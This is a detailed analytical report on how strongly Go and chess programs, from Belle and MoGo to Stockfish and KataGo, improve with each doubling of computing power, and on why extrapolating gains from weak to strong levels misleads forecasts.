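Extra computing power often comes from adding processors, which does not always help as much as adding time. Bourki and colleagues ran MoGo on up to 32 machines, each of which built its own search tree and shared its results for the most important positions several times a second. On 19×19, 32 machines beat a single machine in 95.1% of games, a lead of 515 ± 51 points, or about 103 per doubling of machines. On 9×9, they won 75.9%, a lead of 199 ± 24 points, or 40 per doubling (own arithmetic).

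Bourki and colleagues conclude that MoGo reached a plateau on 9×9 between 8 and 16 machines but kept improving steadily on 19×19. Fuego also gained far more from doubling its threads on 19×19 than on 9×9. Using 9×9 results to predict how much a cluster would help on 19×19 would therefore have given too low an estimate.

The gain from extra machines also depends on how they communicate. In the simplest scheme, each machine searches alone and they combine their results only when the thinking time runs out. On 19×19, with 40 machines on each side, a version that communicated throughout the search beat this scheme in 94% of games. On 9×9 it won 63.6%. A plot of strength against the number of machines can therefore flatten because the machines share results inefficiently, even if a single faster machine would have kept improving.

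Baudiš and Gailly (2011) separated the two effects for Pachi, another Monte Carlo program. They increased its playouts per move and measured its rating automatically against a different Go program, then repeated the experiment on clusters without fast shared memory. Grace, who reproduces their graph, notes that Pachi scaled less well on the clusters, but repeated doublings brought diminishing gains both with and without them. The diminishing gains therefore can't be explained by cluster losses alone.

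### What is a doubling worth in the middle of the range?

Grace estimates from the Pachi curve and Dailey's study that a sixfold speed-up is worth about 260 Elo points in the middle of the range and considerably less above it. A sixfold speed-up is about 2.6 doublings, so this is about 100 points per doubling (own arithmetic). She also estimates that a mid-range program has roughly a 65% chance of beating a copy of itself with half the computing power, which corresponds to a similar Elo difference. Coulom gave similar values per doubling for games between programs, about 70 points on 9×9 and 100 on 19×19, and expected smaller gains against people.

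Such a rule is useful for adjusting ratings when two programs ran on slightly different hardware, which is what Grace needed it for. Over many doublings, it can predict too little or too much. It predicts a gain of 1,500 points for MoGo's fifteen doublings on 9×9, but MoGo gained 2,271. Above half a million playouts, the gain averaged 67 points per doubling, so the rule's 100 points is about 50% too high (own arithmetic). Where "the middle" falls also depends on the range chosen. MoGo gained close to 100 points per doubling between 65,536 and 524,288 playouts, far above the middle of the range that Dailey had covered when he ran his GNU Go test.

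Results against people are rarer and suggest smaller gains. Novack cited The Many Faces of Go, which its makers rated at 1 dan on a standard two-core computer and which held 2 dan on KGS on a machine about six times as powerful. One rank for a sixfold speed-up is about 41 Elo points per doubling by the current European formula, or 67 by the 1998 version (own arithmetic), compared with Grace's 100. The example is weak because it is unclear which country's or server's 1 dan the makers meant, a question topazg raised, and a difference of half a rank would change the answer by half. liquido added that a program loses some efficiency when it spreads its work over several cores.

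### Programs with neural networks

MoGo, FatMan and Pachi judged positions mainly by playing them out to the end. AlphaGo and the programs that followed it also use trained neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, so each step of the search uses far more Go knowledge. Laskos took it as known that AlphaGo became stronger with more hardware, and thought this was why DeepMind brought a large cluster to its match against the professional Lee Sedol. In the same discussion, Matthew Lai, who worked at DeepMind but spoke only for himself, suggested as a reason that each new result changes the search less as the tree grows, so processors lose less by working without the latest results from the others.

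In Laskos's test, Crazy Stone gained more than twice as much per doubling as the 60 points that the older program MoGo gained on 19×19 at 256,000 simulations, a clear difference even allowing for the small number of games. Crazy Stone was almost certainly the stronger player. If so, the gain per doubling does not depend only on a program's strength, and a better method can produce large gains again after an older method's gains have shrunk. Laskos also estimated from online play that Crazy Stone was slightly below professional level on an ordinary PC and at regular professional level on a server with 32 cores and eight graphics processors.

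An advantage can also shrink between the weak and strong ends in training, where computing power is used for learning rather than for choosing moves during a game. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compared KataGo, an open-source program that learns by playing against itself, with Leela Zero, an earlier open-source program that learned in a similar way. KataGo started from random play and trained for a week on about 30 graphics processors. It reached moderate to strong amateur level with 30 to 100 times less self-play computing than Leela Zero had needed, but strong professional level with only about five times less.

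Extrapolating from KataGo's advantage at amateur level would therefore have overestimated the saving at professional level by a factor of 6 to 20 (own arithmetic). Wu based the comparison on estimates of how often each program had run its network, so the exact factors are uncertain. He also warned that he had not tested his methods in longer runs, and that some might have to be changed or phased out to train a program beyond the level KataGo had reached.

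One of those methods was to train KataGo's single network on every board size from 9×9 to 19×19 at once. Wu thought that patterns and tactics learned on small boards helped it on larger ones. His experiments suggested that mixing sizes slightly sped up learning at first but made the network somewhat weaker on 19×19 later in training. He raised the 19×19 board's share of the mixture from 38% to 67% during the run (own arithmetic).

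## What happened when chess strength was extrapolated from shallow searches?

Long before Dailey tested MoGo, Monroe Newborn, one of the two chess authors whose estimates Grace cites, suggested that a brute-force chess program gains 100 rating points whenever its speed doubles. A brute-force program searches all lines of play to a set depth. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times as many positions, it requires about 2.5 doublings in speed, so a ply is worth about 250 points under Newborn's rule. The programs he had observed searched four to six plies deep.

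### Belle against itself

Ken Thompson, who wrote the software for the Bell Labs chess machine Belle, tested the rule in the late 1970s. (The 2022 study of chess ratings and computing power is by a different Thompson.) He ran matches between copies of Belle that differed only in how many plies they searched, so chess knowledge and playing style could not affect the comparison.

In his first experiment, each version played 20 games against the version that searched one ply deeper, starting with three plies against four and ending with eight against nine. Belle at four plies beat Belle at three 16 points to 4, a lead of 241 Elo points with a standard error of 97. Belle at five plies beat Belle at four 14.5 to 5.5, a lead of 168 with a standard error of 87 (own arithmetic). Draws make the true errors somewhat smaller. Both results fit Newborn's 250 points per ply, but they fit 150 about as well.

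In the second, larger experiment, every version of Belle from four to nine plies played 20 games against every other, for 300 games in all. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, who designed Belle's hardware, reported that Newborn's rule held from four to six plies, the range Newborn had observed. At greater depths, Belle's rating rose more slowly than the rule predicted.

Other writers have described the same matches differently. Grace, following Levy and Newborn, puts the gain at around 200 points per ply between ratings of 1400 and 2000, with a slowdown above a rating of 2000 and a depth of seven plies. She adds that Newborn found a similar slowdown in his own study, but that the accounts give no figure for how fast the gain fell. Some later researchers took Belle's results as evidence that strength rises almost linearly from three to nine plies.

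With so few games, it is hard to say who is right. If the gain fell from 250 points for one ply to 150 for a later one, the measured difference would have a standard error of about 130 points with 20 games in each match, which is larger than the 100-point fall itself. Reducing the error to 50 points would take about 140 games in each match (own arithmetic). The all-play-all experiment provides more information than any single pair of matches, but each version still played only 100 games.

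Longer matches at greater depth took a lot of computing time. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions examined by 5.5, so a nine-ply search examines about 5,000 times as many as a four-ply search (own arithmetic). The slowdown therefore appeared at the depths where it was hardest for Ken Thompson to check.

In a 2005 interview, he recalled that the curve had been levelling off, but that Belle was still on its steep part, so he could not tell where it turned. He also remembered a rough calculation from the early 1980s that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be strong enough to compete for the world title.

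In a comment on hippke's 2021 forum post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning, doubts that Belle's curve was levelling off in any important sense. He suspects that Belle would have kept improving much as Jones's Hex programs did, and that chess programmers mistook a logarithm or a power law for a curve that was levelling off. He notes that Ken Thompson had little computing power to spare, apparently never returned to the question after the 1980s, and considered only a fixed number of points per ply.

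Branwen is right that the experiments were too small to show what happened beyond nine plies. But a logarithmic relationship can't explain the reported slowdown. Each ply multiplies the number of positions by about the same factor, so if strength rose with the logarithm of computing effort, every ply would add the same number of points. A power law is a better candidate because the gain can shrink slightly with every doubling of computing effort while much improvement remains.

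Heinz, a computer chess researcher, eventually showed with 95% confidence that the gain from an extra ply falls with depth. He first reanalysed the published self-play experiments in chess, checkers and Othello, and found that none had shown diminishing returns with statistical confidence. He then ran 17,150 games with Fritz 6, one of the strongest chess programs of its time, in matches between versions one ply apart, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. Each match had between 1,050 and 3,000 games, which at a score of 70% gives a standard error of 7 to 12 Elo points, compared with about 90 for Belle (own arithmetic). Haworth, in *Self-Play*, later recalculated the statistics and found the evidence stronger than Heinz had claimed.

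### The forecast for Deep Thought's successor

Ten years before that, the team that built the chess machine Deep Thought had published a forecast that depended on the gain per ply staying constant. Deep Thought began as a graduate project at Carnegie Mellon University and beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed its chips, later wrote that one of his original aims was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle became a thousand times faster.

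In the *Scientific American* article *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) estimated how strong Deep Thought's successor would be. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and had played at a level above 2600 since reaching that speed. The successor, which members of the team were designing at IBM, would examine a billion positions a second. They wrote that if the observed relation between speed and strength held, the new machine would play at a level of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record.

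Their figures are consistent with one another. A billion positions a second is 1,333 times Deep Thought's speed. According to the article, each extra ply requires searching about six times as many positions, so the extra speed adds 4.0 plies. The article also says that programmers in the 1970s had found that each ply added about 200 points, so four plies would add 800 points and raise the rating from 2600 to 3400. This amounts to 77 points per doubling of speed (own arithmetic). The weak point is the 200 points per ply. The leading program of the 1970s, from Northwestern University, passed 2000 points only in 1979, so the forecast applied a gain measured mostly below 2000 to the range between 2600 and 3400.

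Pierre Nolot, a chess commentator for the magazine's French edition, pointed out that a machine rated 3400, as forecast, would crush Kasparov, scoring about 24 points in a 25-game match. He asked why the team spoke only of a serious challenge to the champion. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated Nolot's comments for an internet newsgroup, and Hsu replied there that the 3400 figure came from "simple minded extrapolation". Hsu thought the English version had made the team's reservations fairly obvious.

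The successor became Deep Blue, which lost its first match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the second in 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the 1997 machine in enough detail to compare it with the forecast.

| | Forecast in 1990 | Deep Blue in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | a billion | 200 million sustained, about a billion at most |
| Ordinary search depth | 14 or 15 plies | about 12 plies |
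| Depth in forcing lines | 30 to 60 plies | about 40 plies |
| Lead over Kasparov | 500 Elo points | 58 Elo points, from six games |
| Year | perhaps 1992 | 1997 |

The lead of 58 points is this report's own calculation and has a standard error of up to 144 points. Six games are therefore far too few to rate Deep Blue, but they make a lead of 500 points very unlikely, because a player with that lead would expect to score 5.7 out of 6.

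Hardware explains part of the shortfall, because Deep Blue's sustained speed was 267 times Deep Thought's instead of 1,333 times. On the 1990 assumptions, that speed still makes Deep Blue 620 points stronger than Deep Thought and 320 points stronger than Kasparov, with an expected score of 5.2 against him (own arithmetic). The lower speed therefore doesn't fully explain the shortfall, although bad luck can't be ruled out in a single short match.

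Deep Blue also had advantages that the 1990 calculation left out. After the 1996 defeat, Hsu concluded that computing speed apparently wasn't enough, because Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two games easily. The team could have made the 1997 system two to four times faster with more software work, but chose to give it more chess knowledge. If the match result accurately reflects its strength, Deep Blue was about 360 points stronger than Deep Thought after eight doublings of speed, or 45 points per doubling (own arithmetic). Part of that gain must have come from the added knowledge.

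A comparison between a single Deep Blue chip and the full machine suggests the same thing. In his conference slides *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu judged that one chip, searching 2.5 million positions a second, already seemed to play like a strong grandmaster. The full machine was 80 times as fast. At 200 rating points per ply, it should have been about 490 points stronger than one chip (own arithmetic), which is hard to reconcile with its one-point match win over Kasparov. However, Hsu's judgement of the single chip was only an impression.

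The same slides include a graph of rating against search depth, with a target zone for Deep Blue at the upper end. Five of the other eight points show Belle searching from four to eight plies.

The historical record made a constant gain per ply look better supported than it was. Levy and Newborn had defended the figure of 200 points per ply by showing that the best programs gained about that much for each ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace objects that this would leave almost no improvement from software in eleven years, which she finds implausible. For example, Deep Thought was almost five times as fast as Belle, which should have been worth about 170 points, but its official rating of 2552 was about 300 points higher than Belle's (own arithmetic). Deep Thought also had better software, including a rule for searching further whenever a player had only one good reply.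 Such improvements can keep the historical gain per ply constant even while the gain from speed alone is falling.

Ken Thompson's rough calculation was much more accurate than the forecast of 3400. Deep Blue searched about 12 plies and played at world championship level, as Thompson recalled predicting. He put Belle at about 2300 points with eight plies, so reaching Kasparov's rating of about 2800 at 12 or 13 plies implies a gain of only 100 to 125 points per ply (own arithmetic), at most half of Newborn's figure. But Thompson described the calculation eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and the agreement is partly luck because Deep Blue also had extra knowledge and searched forcing lines deeply.

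### Twelve doublings of Stockfish 8

Modern programs allow a much longer test, since a researcher can slow one program down step by step. The post by hippke does this with Stockfish 8, a leading chess program released in 2016, to estimate how well a modern program would have played on the computers of earlier decades.

The experiment used a ladder, which avoids matches too one-sided to measure the difference in strength. A later post by hippke, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, describes one such match, between a recent version of Stockfish and Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, on the same modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games.

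The ladder starts from Stockfish 8's rating of 3302 on CCRL, a list that rates chess programs against each other. Stockfish earned that rating playing 40 moves in 15 minutes on an older processor, where it examined about 17.5 million positions per move. On a faster computer, hippke gave it the same number of positions, played it against a copy with half the thinking time, and subtracted the rating difference from 3302. He kept halving the time until Stockfish examined only 4,300 positions per move.

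| Positions per move (thousands) | Rating | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1903 | – |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 335 |
| 17.1 | 2439 | 201 |
| 34.1 | 2716 | 277 |
| 68.3 | 2802 | 86 |
| 136.5 | 2977 | 175 |
| 273.1 | 3030 | 53 |
| 546.1 | 3097 | 67 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 108 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 35 |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 28 |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 20 |
| 17,476 | 3302 | 14 |

The bottom four doublings add 899 points, or about 225 each. The middle four add 403, or about 101 each, and the top four add 97, or about 24 each.

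Suppose a forecaster has measured Stockfish 8 only up to 68,300 positions per move, where its rating is 2802, and expects 225 points from every further doubling. After eight more doublings, the predicted rating is 2802 + 8 × 225, or about 4600. The measured rating is 3302, almost 1,300 points lower. The forecaster would also expect Stockfish to climb from 2802 to 3302 in just over two doublings instead of eight, underestimating the necessary computing power by a factor of about 55 (own arithmetic).

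Extrapolating only from the strong end produces the opposite error. Starting at 3205 points and subtracting 24 points for each of eight halvings of the search size predicts a rating of about 3010 for Stockfish at 4,300 positions per move. Its actual rating was 1903, so the forecast is about 1,100 points too high (own arithmetic). The forecast puts the program far above Kasparov's level, when it actually plays like a club player.

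Both forecasters would have had good reason to trust their lines from their own measurements alone. The four gains at the top shrink from 35 to 14 points, but with 100 games per match these differences are well within the error. The gains at the bottom vary so much that a constant gain of 225 points would seem a reasonable summary.

### How far to trust the ladder

hippke played 100 games for the first matches and raised the number to 1,000 in the lower half of the ladder. The average gain over the top four doublings has a standard error of at most about 17 points, and probably much less, because strong programs draw often. The average over the bottom four has an error of about 7 (own arithmetic). The fall from 225 points per doubling to 24 is therefore beyond doubt, though any single step near the top could easily be twice as large as measured, or zero.

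Chance does not explain all of the unevenness lower down. In the 1,000-game matches, successive doublings from 17,100 to 136,500 positions added 277, 86 and 175 points, each with an error of only about 11 to 15 points (own arithmetic). Timing may have contributed. The computer in hippke's worked example examines 7.8 million positions a second, so 4,300 positions take about half a millisecond, and a tiny delay could matter at the bottom of the ladder.

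The matches are also self-play, which tends to exaggerate rating differences. According to hippke's later post, Stockfish's developers found a gap of 631 points between versions 3 and 13 by playing versions of Stockfish against each other, but the gap is 379 on the CCRL list, where they face many other programs. If self-play exaggerated every step of the ladder by the same proportion, the upward forecast would still be nearly 800 points too high (own arithmetic). The exaggeration could also differ between strong and weak versions, and nobody has measured it along the ladder.

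The bottom of the ladder may also be steeper than it needs to be, because Stockfish 8 at 4,300 positions per move may play worse than a program designed for so small a search. Developers tune chess programs to win competitions, where the programs examine many millions of positions per move, and test new versions in faster games with a few million. hippke believes that nobody optimizes performance much below that.

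The ladder also covers only one program. When asked about the sharp flattening, hippke added results from an earlier experiment with Houdini 3, a leading program in 2013. Houdini's gain fell below 70 points per doubling only above about 4 million positions per move, whereas Stockfish 8's fell below that level at about 1 million. The curves have similar shapes, but Houdini's decline began two doublings later, so a forecaster could not have used one program's turning point to predict the other's. One commenter suggested that the difference comes from how the developers tuned the two programs, but the cause is unclear.

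Chess programmers commonly used a rule of 70 points per doubling, but hippke came to doubt it. Over all twelve doublings, the rule predicts a gain of 840 points for Stockfish 8, below the measured 1,399. Over the top four, where the program was strongest, it predicts 280, nearly three times the measured 97 (own arithmetic).

### A self-taught program in 2026

Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3 evaluate positions using rules that people wrote. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, September 2026) traced a similar curve for a program that learned by playing against itself. Braun trained a small neural network for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, starting from random play. The program uses the network in a tree search, as AlphaGo did. After training, Braun kept the network fixed and changed only the number of searches the program could make before each move.

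The opponents were copies of Stockfish 13 limited to between 1,000 and 200,000 positions per move. Braun took their ratings from a published calibration. At each search budget, the program played 100 games against each of two opponents. The ratings below come from the closer of the two matches, and the gains per doubling were calculated for this report.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row | Gain per doubling |
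|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | – | – |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 | – |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 | 41 |

Search raised the program's rating from 1658 to 3251 without changing what the network had learned. Only 137 of those 1,593 points came from the last tenfold increase in searches, although that increase accounted for nine-tenths of the searches. Extrapolating from the ratings at 100 and 1,000 searches, with another 469 points for each further tenfold increase, would have predicted a rating of about 3860 at the largest number of searches, roughly 610 points too high (own arithmetic).

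The steep fall in gains after 1,000 searches is clear despite the short matches, but the smaller fall from 189 to 137 points is not, since each gain has a standard error of about 35 points (own arithmetic). The last tenfold increase in searches is worth 179 points instead of 137 if only the easier of the two opponents at each budget is counted. Braun's intervals also leave out errors in the published calibration.

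The calibration also covers a range of search sizes, and it shows that the gain per doubling need not fall steadily. Stockfish 13 gains 190 points between 1,000 and 2,000 positions per move, 250 between 5,000 and 10,000, and 130 between 100,000 and 200,000. A straight line through the first doubling predicts 3150 points at 200,000 positions, close to the calibrated 3230, but only because the later rise and fall in the gain nearly cancel. A line through the doubling from 5,000 to 10,000 predicts 3550, which is 320 too high (own arithmetic).

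At the largest budgets, Braun's program saved time by following several lines of play at once, four at 10,000 searches and sixteen at 100,000. It chose each line without yet knowing the results of the others. Braun estimated that each doubling of the number of lines made the program 6.4 points weaker, give or take 4.7. Correcting for this raises the gain from the last tenfold increase in searches to about 150 points (own arithmetic), which is still less than a third of the gain between 100 and 1,000 searches.

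## Why can gains at the weak end fail to continue at the strong end?

MoGo, Stockfish 8 and Braun's program all gained fewer points per doubling at the top of their range than at the bottom. Several causes can produce this decline, and each implies a different forecast. If search can't correct a program's remaining errors, more computing power won't restore the gain, but better Go or chess knowledge might. If the opponents have changed, the gain may reappear against other opponents. If most games end in draws, a program can keep improving while its rating hardly moves.

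### Errors that more playouts do not correct

A weak program loses many games through short tactical blunders, such as overlooking a capture a few moves ahead. Doubling its search removes many of these blunders, but helps much less when its playouts are consistently wrong about a position. Suppose Black is certain to lose, but the playouts give Black a 40% chance of winning. The standard error of that estimate is 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 independent playouts and 0.14 with 128,000 (own arithmetic). More playouts make the estimate more precise, but it is still wrong by 40 points. The search tree can correct it only by growing deep enough to reach positions that the playouts evaluate correctly.

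In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (2013), Huang and Müller tested ten leading programs on 9×9 positions designed to expose such misjudgements. They doubled the number of playouts seven times, from 1,000 to 128,000.

One set contained 33 positions with a seki, a standoff in which neither player can capture the other's stones without losing their own. Both players should usually leave a seki alone, but playouts with no knowledge of it often play there and lose stones. White was to move in every position and had at least one winning move, sometimes a pass. Zen and Steenvreter solved all 33 at their best, The Many Faces of Go solved 32 and Crazy Stone 30. Fuego, whose playouts had no knowledge of seki, failed on about half of them. Extra playouts helped only slightly, except for Aya, which went from solving 27 positions to 32. GNU Go, which relied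 largely on built-in Go knowledge, solved 29.

The other set had 15 positions with Black to move in which White was winning with two "safe" groups. A competent player could easily keep both groups alive, but they often died in playouts. If each group survives in 60% of playouts and the two fights are independent, both survive in only 36%, so the program estimates that Black is ahead. Huang and Müller also made two easier variants of each position, in which extra stones made one of the groups almost impossible to kill.

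A program passed if its estimate of Black's winning chance was at or below a threshold of 30%, 40% or 50%. Seven of the ten programs could report their estimates, and most of those seven failed more than half of the two-group positions even at the 50% threshold. At 30%, Fuego solved none with any number of playouts, and Gomorra solved one, with 8,000. The programs could often solve the easier variants by search because these contained only one fight. Zen did by far the best and solved most of the two-group positions as well. Its developers described its playouts as slow but very well informed.

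A weakness seen in actual play motivated the test positions. When Fuego played the professional Ping-Chiang Chou in Barcelona in 2010, Chou considered the game over at move 12, but Fuego still estimated its chances at near 50% for another thirty moves.

An example with figures invented for this report shows how such errors bend a rating curve. A program plays a fixed opponent and loses whenever it blunders, and each doubling of its search halves its chance of blundering in a game. In one version, it wins all its other games. In the other, it also loses the 20% of games in which it misjudges a position, however long it searches.

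| Chance of a blunder | Score without misjudgements | Gain (Elo) | Score with misjudgements | Gain (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | – | 16% | – |
| 40% | 60% | 311 | 48% | 274 |
| 20% | 80% | 170 | 64% | 114 |
| 10% | 90% | 141 | 72% | 64 |
| 5% | 95% | 130 | 76% | 36 |

The gain settles at about 120 points per doubling for a program without misjudgements, but for a program with them, all further doublings together can add only 41 points. A forecaster who saw just the first doubling could not tell the two programs apart, because the error on each gain is nearly 60 points with 100 games per match.

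Huang and Müller chose positions that were hard for Monte Carlo programs and did not measure how often such positions arise in games, so their results can't be used to estimate the size of this effect in Elo points. They also found that programs of similar strength could differ greatly in how they handled the positions and in how much extra playouts helped them.

If misjudgements cause the flattening, better judgement should change what extra search can achieve. Crazy Stone gained a lot per doubling after it added neural networks, which fits that prediction. Endgame tables in chess, which store perfect play for positions with few pieces, are a related example. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish developers' wiki, reports that six-piece tables added about 16 Elo points to Stockfish 11. They added only 7 to Stockfish 12, which introduced a neural network to evaluate positions, and 3 to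 Stockfish 15. The tables had been correcting errors that search alone did not fix, and the newer versions made fewer of those errors.

### Gains that depend on the opponent

Coulom's rule of thumb is that a gain measured against other Monte Carlo programs halves against GNU Go and may shrink further against people. In *Go questions*, he says he sometimes measured a 100-point improvement in Crazy Stone against programs but saw almost none against people on KGS. He concluded that Elo ratings were "a bit meaningless".

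Dailey's 2008 ratings, which McIntyre forwarded, can be used to check MoGo. For every third version, the table compares the version's rating against GNU Go alone with its rating in the full study.

| Playouts per move | Rating against GNU Go only | Rating in full study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1004 | 688 | +316 |
| 1,024 | 1711 | 1554 | +157 |
| 8,192 | 2016 | 2058 | −42 |
| 65,536 | 2319 | 2470 | −151 |

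From the weakest version to the strongest, MoGo gained 1,782 points in the full study but only 1,315 against GNU Go, about three-quarters as much (own arithmetic). The weakest version won only 1% of its games against GNU Go, so its rating from those games is very uncertain, but the gap remains without it. From 1,024 playouts upwards, MoGo gained 916 points in the full study and 608 against GNU Go, and the second figure has a standard error of only about 37 (own arithmetic).

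Dailey's different GNU Go settings probably don't explain the difference. Under the Elo model, a stronger or weaker GNU Go would shift all of MoGo's ratings equally, leaving the gaps between them unchanged. MoGo's shortfall against GNU Go is smaller than Coulom's rule predicts, but that rule came from changes to Crazy Stone's software as well as its general testing, so there is no reason to expect exactly the same ratio.

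Shared weaknesses are a likely explanation. Two versions of MoGo misjudge many of the same positions, so neither can exploit the other's mistakes, and the version with more playouts wins through better tactics. GNU Go chooses moves differently and can, even by accident, reach positions that MoGo misjudges however many playouts it runs, so extra playouts change the result of fewer games.

The gain per doubling doesn't have to fall as a program gets stronger. The ratio of MoGo's gains in the two tests was 82% over the first three doublings, 61% over the next three and 74% over the last three (own arithmetic), with no clear trend. But a forecast can go wrong if the opponents change along the way. Suppose a program needs 500 more points to reach a target level among human players. If it gains 100 points per doubling against other programs, five doublings, or 32 times the computing power, seem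 to be enough. If each doubling adds only 50 points against people, the program needs ten doublings, or 1,024 times the power (own arithmetic).

Very strong Go programs, including KataGo, have lost to specially trained opponents that players much weaker than these programs could beat. In tests published in 2024, retrained versions of KataGo resisted the known attacks but still lost to newly trained opponents.

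### Draws and the ceiling in chess

Strong chess programs rarely lose to each other from a balanced opening. The Stockfish developers' FAQ puts the draw rate between top programs of similar strength at close to 100%, especially in longer games. In its example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, the winner took about 90% of the decisive games, but its overall score of 58.5% amounts to a lead of only 60 Elo points (own arithmetic).

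Draws limit how large a lead can be. If a fraction d of games end in draws and the stronger program wins all the others, it scores 1 − d/2. Its lead is then

largest possible lead = 400 × log10((2 − d)/d).

If a program draws 50% of its games against an opponent and wins the rest, its Elo lead is 191 points. The lead falls to 35 points with 90% draws and to less than 4 with 99% (own arithmetic). A program can therefore keep finding better moves without gaining many points if its opponent already plays well enough to draw.

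Adam Hair played the chess program Gaviota against a copy of itself that searched twice as many positions per move. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, he reports that the gain from doubling fell from 194 Elo points at 2,000 positions to 124 at 128,000. When he left out draws, the gain fell only from 265 to 245, so most of the decline came from the growing share of draws.

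Schröder (2021), in *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches*, ran a similar test with a much stronger program, Stockfish 14. One copy had one second per move and the other had two, four or eight, which gave it a lead of 37, 70 and 87 points respectively. The last doubling therefore added only 17 points, with a standard error of about 9 (own arithmetic). The eight-second copy won 132 games, lost 7 and drew 361. At that draw rate, even winning every decisive game would give a lead of only about 100 points (own arithmetic).

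Schröder started his games from balanced positions. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival program Komodo, pointed out in the same thread that this would produce many draws and small gains. He expected doubling the time from one second to two to add 100 points or more if the openings gave one side a large enough advantage. H. G. Muller, another chess programmer, made a similar suggestion in Hair's thread. If every game starts on the edge between a draw and a win, a slightly better player should be able to turn its advantage into points.

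### Does doubling the speed still help Stockfish?

Blass (March 2026) claimed in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that doubling a chess program's speed used to add about 70 Elo points, but that top programs now gain almost nothing from it.

The developers' measurements support the first half of his claim. Starting from games with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move, an older version of Stockfish gained 218 points from eight times as much time, or about 73 points per doubling (own arithmetic).

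*Useful data* includes matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 in which only Stockfish 14 got extra time. Each match had more than 70,000 games, so the standard errors are about one point or less. The developers used two sets of openings, one fairly balanced and the other with a clear advantage for one side. I calculated how much each doubling of time helped Stockfish 14, and the table shows the results.

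| Openings and starting time | Gain per doubling, from 1 to 4 times the time | Gain from 4 to 8 times the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly balanced, 10 seconds | 49 | 26 |
| Fairly balanced, 60 seconds | 26 | 12 |
| Unbalanced, 10 seconds | 62 | 59 |
| Unbalanced, 60 seconds | 38 | 42 |

Blass is therefore nearly right about long games from balanced openings, where the last doubling added 12 points, but the same doubling added 42 points from unbalanced openings. His claim describes the games people usually play with these programs, but it does not show that extra search has stopped finding better moves. In Schröder's thread, Blass described a 40-game match in which one copy of Stockfish had ten times as much time as the other, and won 3 games and drew 37. That is a gain of about 8 points per doubling, though with so few games the true gain could easily be twice as large or close to zero (own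 arithmetic).

The developers also use a measure that depends much less on the openings. They play every opening twice, with the programs swapping colours, and count the pairs each program wins, ignoring tied pairs and counting 2–0 wins double. The measure is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the two totals, so its points are not Elo points. In the 60-second games from fairly balanced openings, Stockfish 14 gained 52 of these points per doubling at first and 53 from the last doubling (own arithmetic), while its gain in Elo points halved.

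The direction of a trend can depend on the measure. From fairly balanced openings, Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 shrank from 108 Elo points in 10-second games to 72 in 60-second games. From unbalanced openings, it stayed at about 165 points. But the lead grew when measured by how much more time Stockfish 14 needed to match Stockfish 17, from about six times as much in the fast games to an estimated sixteen times as much in the slow ones. The developers extrapolated the last figure from tests that went only up to eight times as much.

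Newer versions of Stockfish also still benefit from small amounts of extra time when draws are less common. The later copy of *Useful data* reports that 20% more time gave Stockfish 17.1 a lead of 29 ± 4 points over itself, and gave the much weaker Stockfish 5 a lead of 31 ± 10. Just under half of the games in each match were drawn. In a tournament among versions 7 to 15, played from unbalanced openings, the gain fell from 38 points for the oldest version to 25 for the newest.

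Nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect chess. In the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, Laskos extrapolated that Komodo would stop gaining from doubled thinking time at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, because every game against itself would end in a draw. Stockfish 15.1 later passed 4000 on some lists, but those ratings came from different pools of players, so they don't settle whether he was right. Developers can still measure improvements in the strongest programs. According to its 2026 announcement, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over Stockfish 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost.

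### When the weak end predicts too little

In the examples so far, a forecaster extrapolating from the weak end would expect too much progress. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers are a counterexample. These programs determine whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. They compete on collections of such problems, and later competitions reuse some of them.

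Grace compared the fastest solution times for 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. She grouped the problems by their fastest time in the earlier competition.

| First solution time | Problems | Yearly time reduction, all | Yearly reduction, 2007–2009 | Yearly reduction, 2009–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 20 | 9% | 8% | 21% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 59 | 14% | 12% | 21% |
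| Over 100 seconds | 110 | 24% | 16% | 43% |

A forecaster with data only on the easiest problems would expect solvers to become about 2.6 times as fast in ten years. At the rate for the hardest problems, they would become more than 15 times as fast (own arithmetic).

The real difference between easy and hard problems is probably smaller than the measured one. Solvers improved faster after 2009, and a third of the hardest problems came from that period, compared with two of the twenty easiest. If the hardest group had contained the same mix of periods as the easiest, its yearly reduction in solution time would have been about 18% instead of 24% (own arithmetic). Chance also exaggerates the difference. Grace notes that solution time is a noisy measure of difficulty. Some problems are in the slow group because solvers were unlucky the first time, and these would tend to be solved faster two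 years later even if solvers had not improved.

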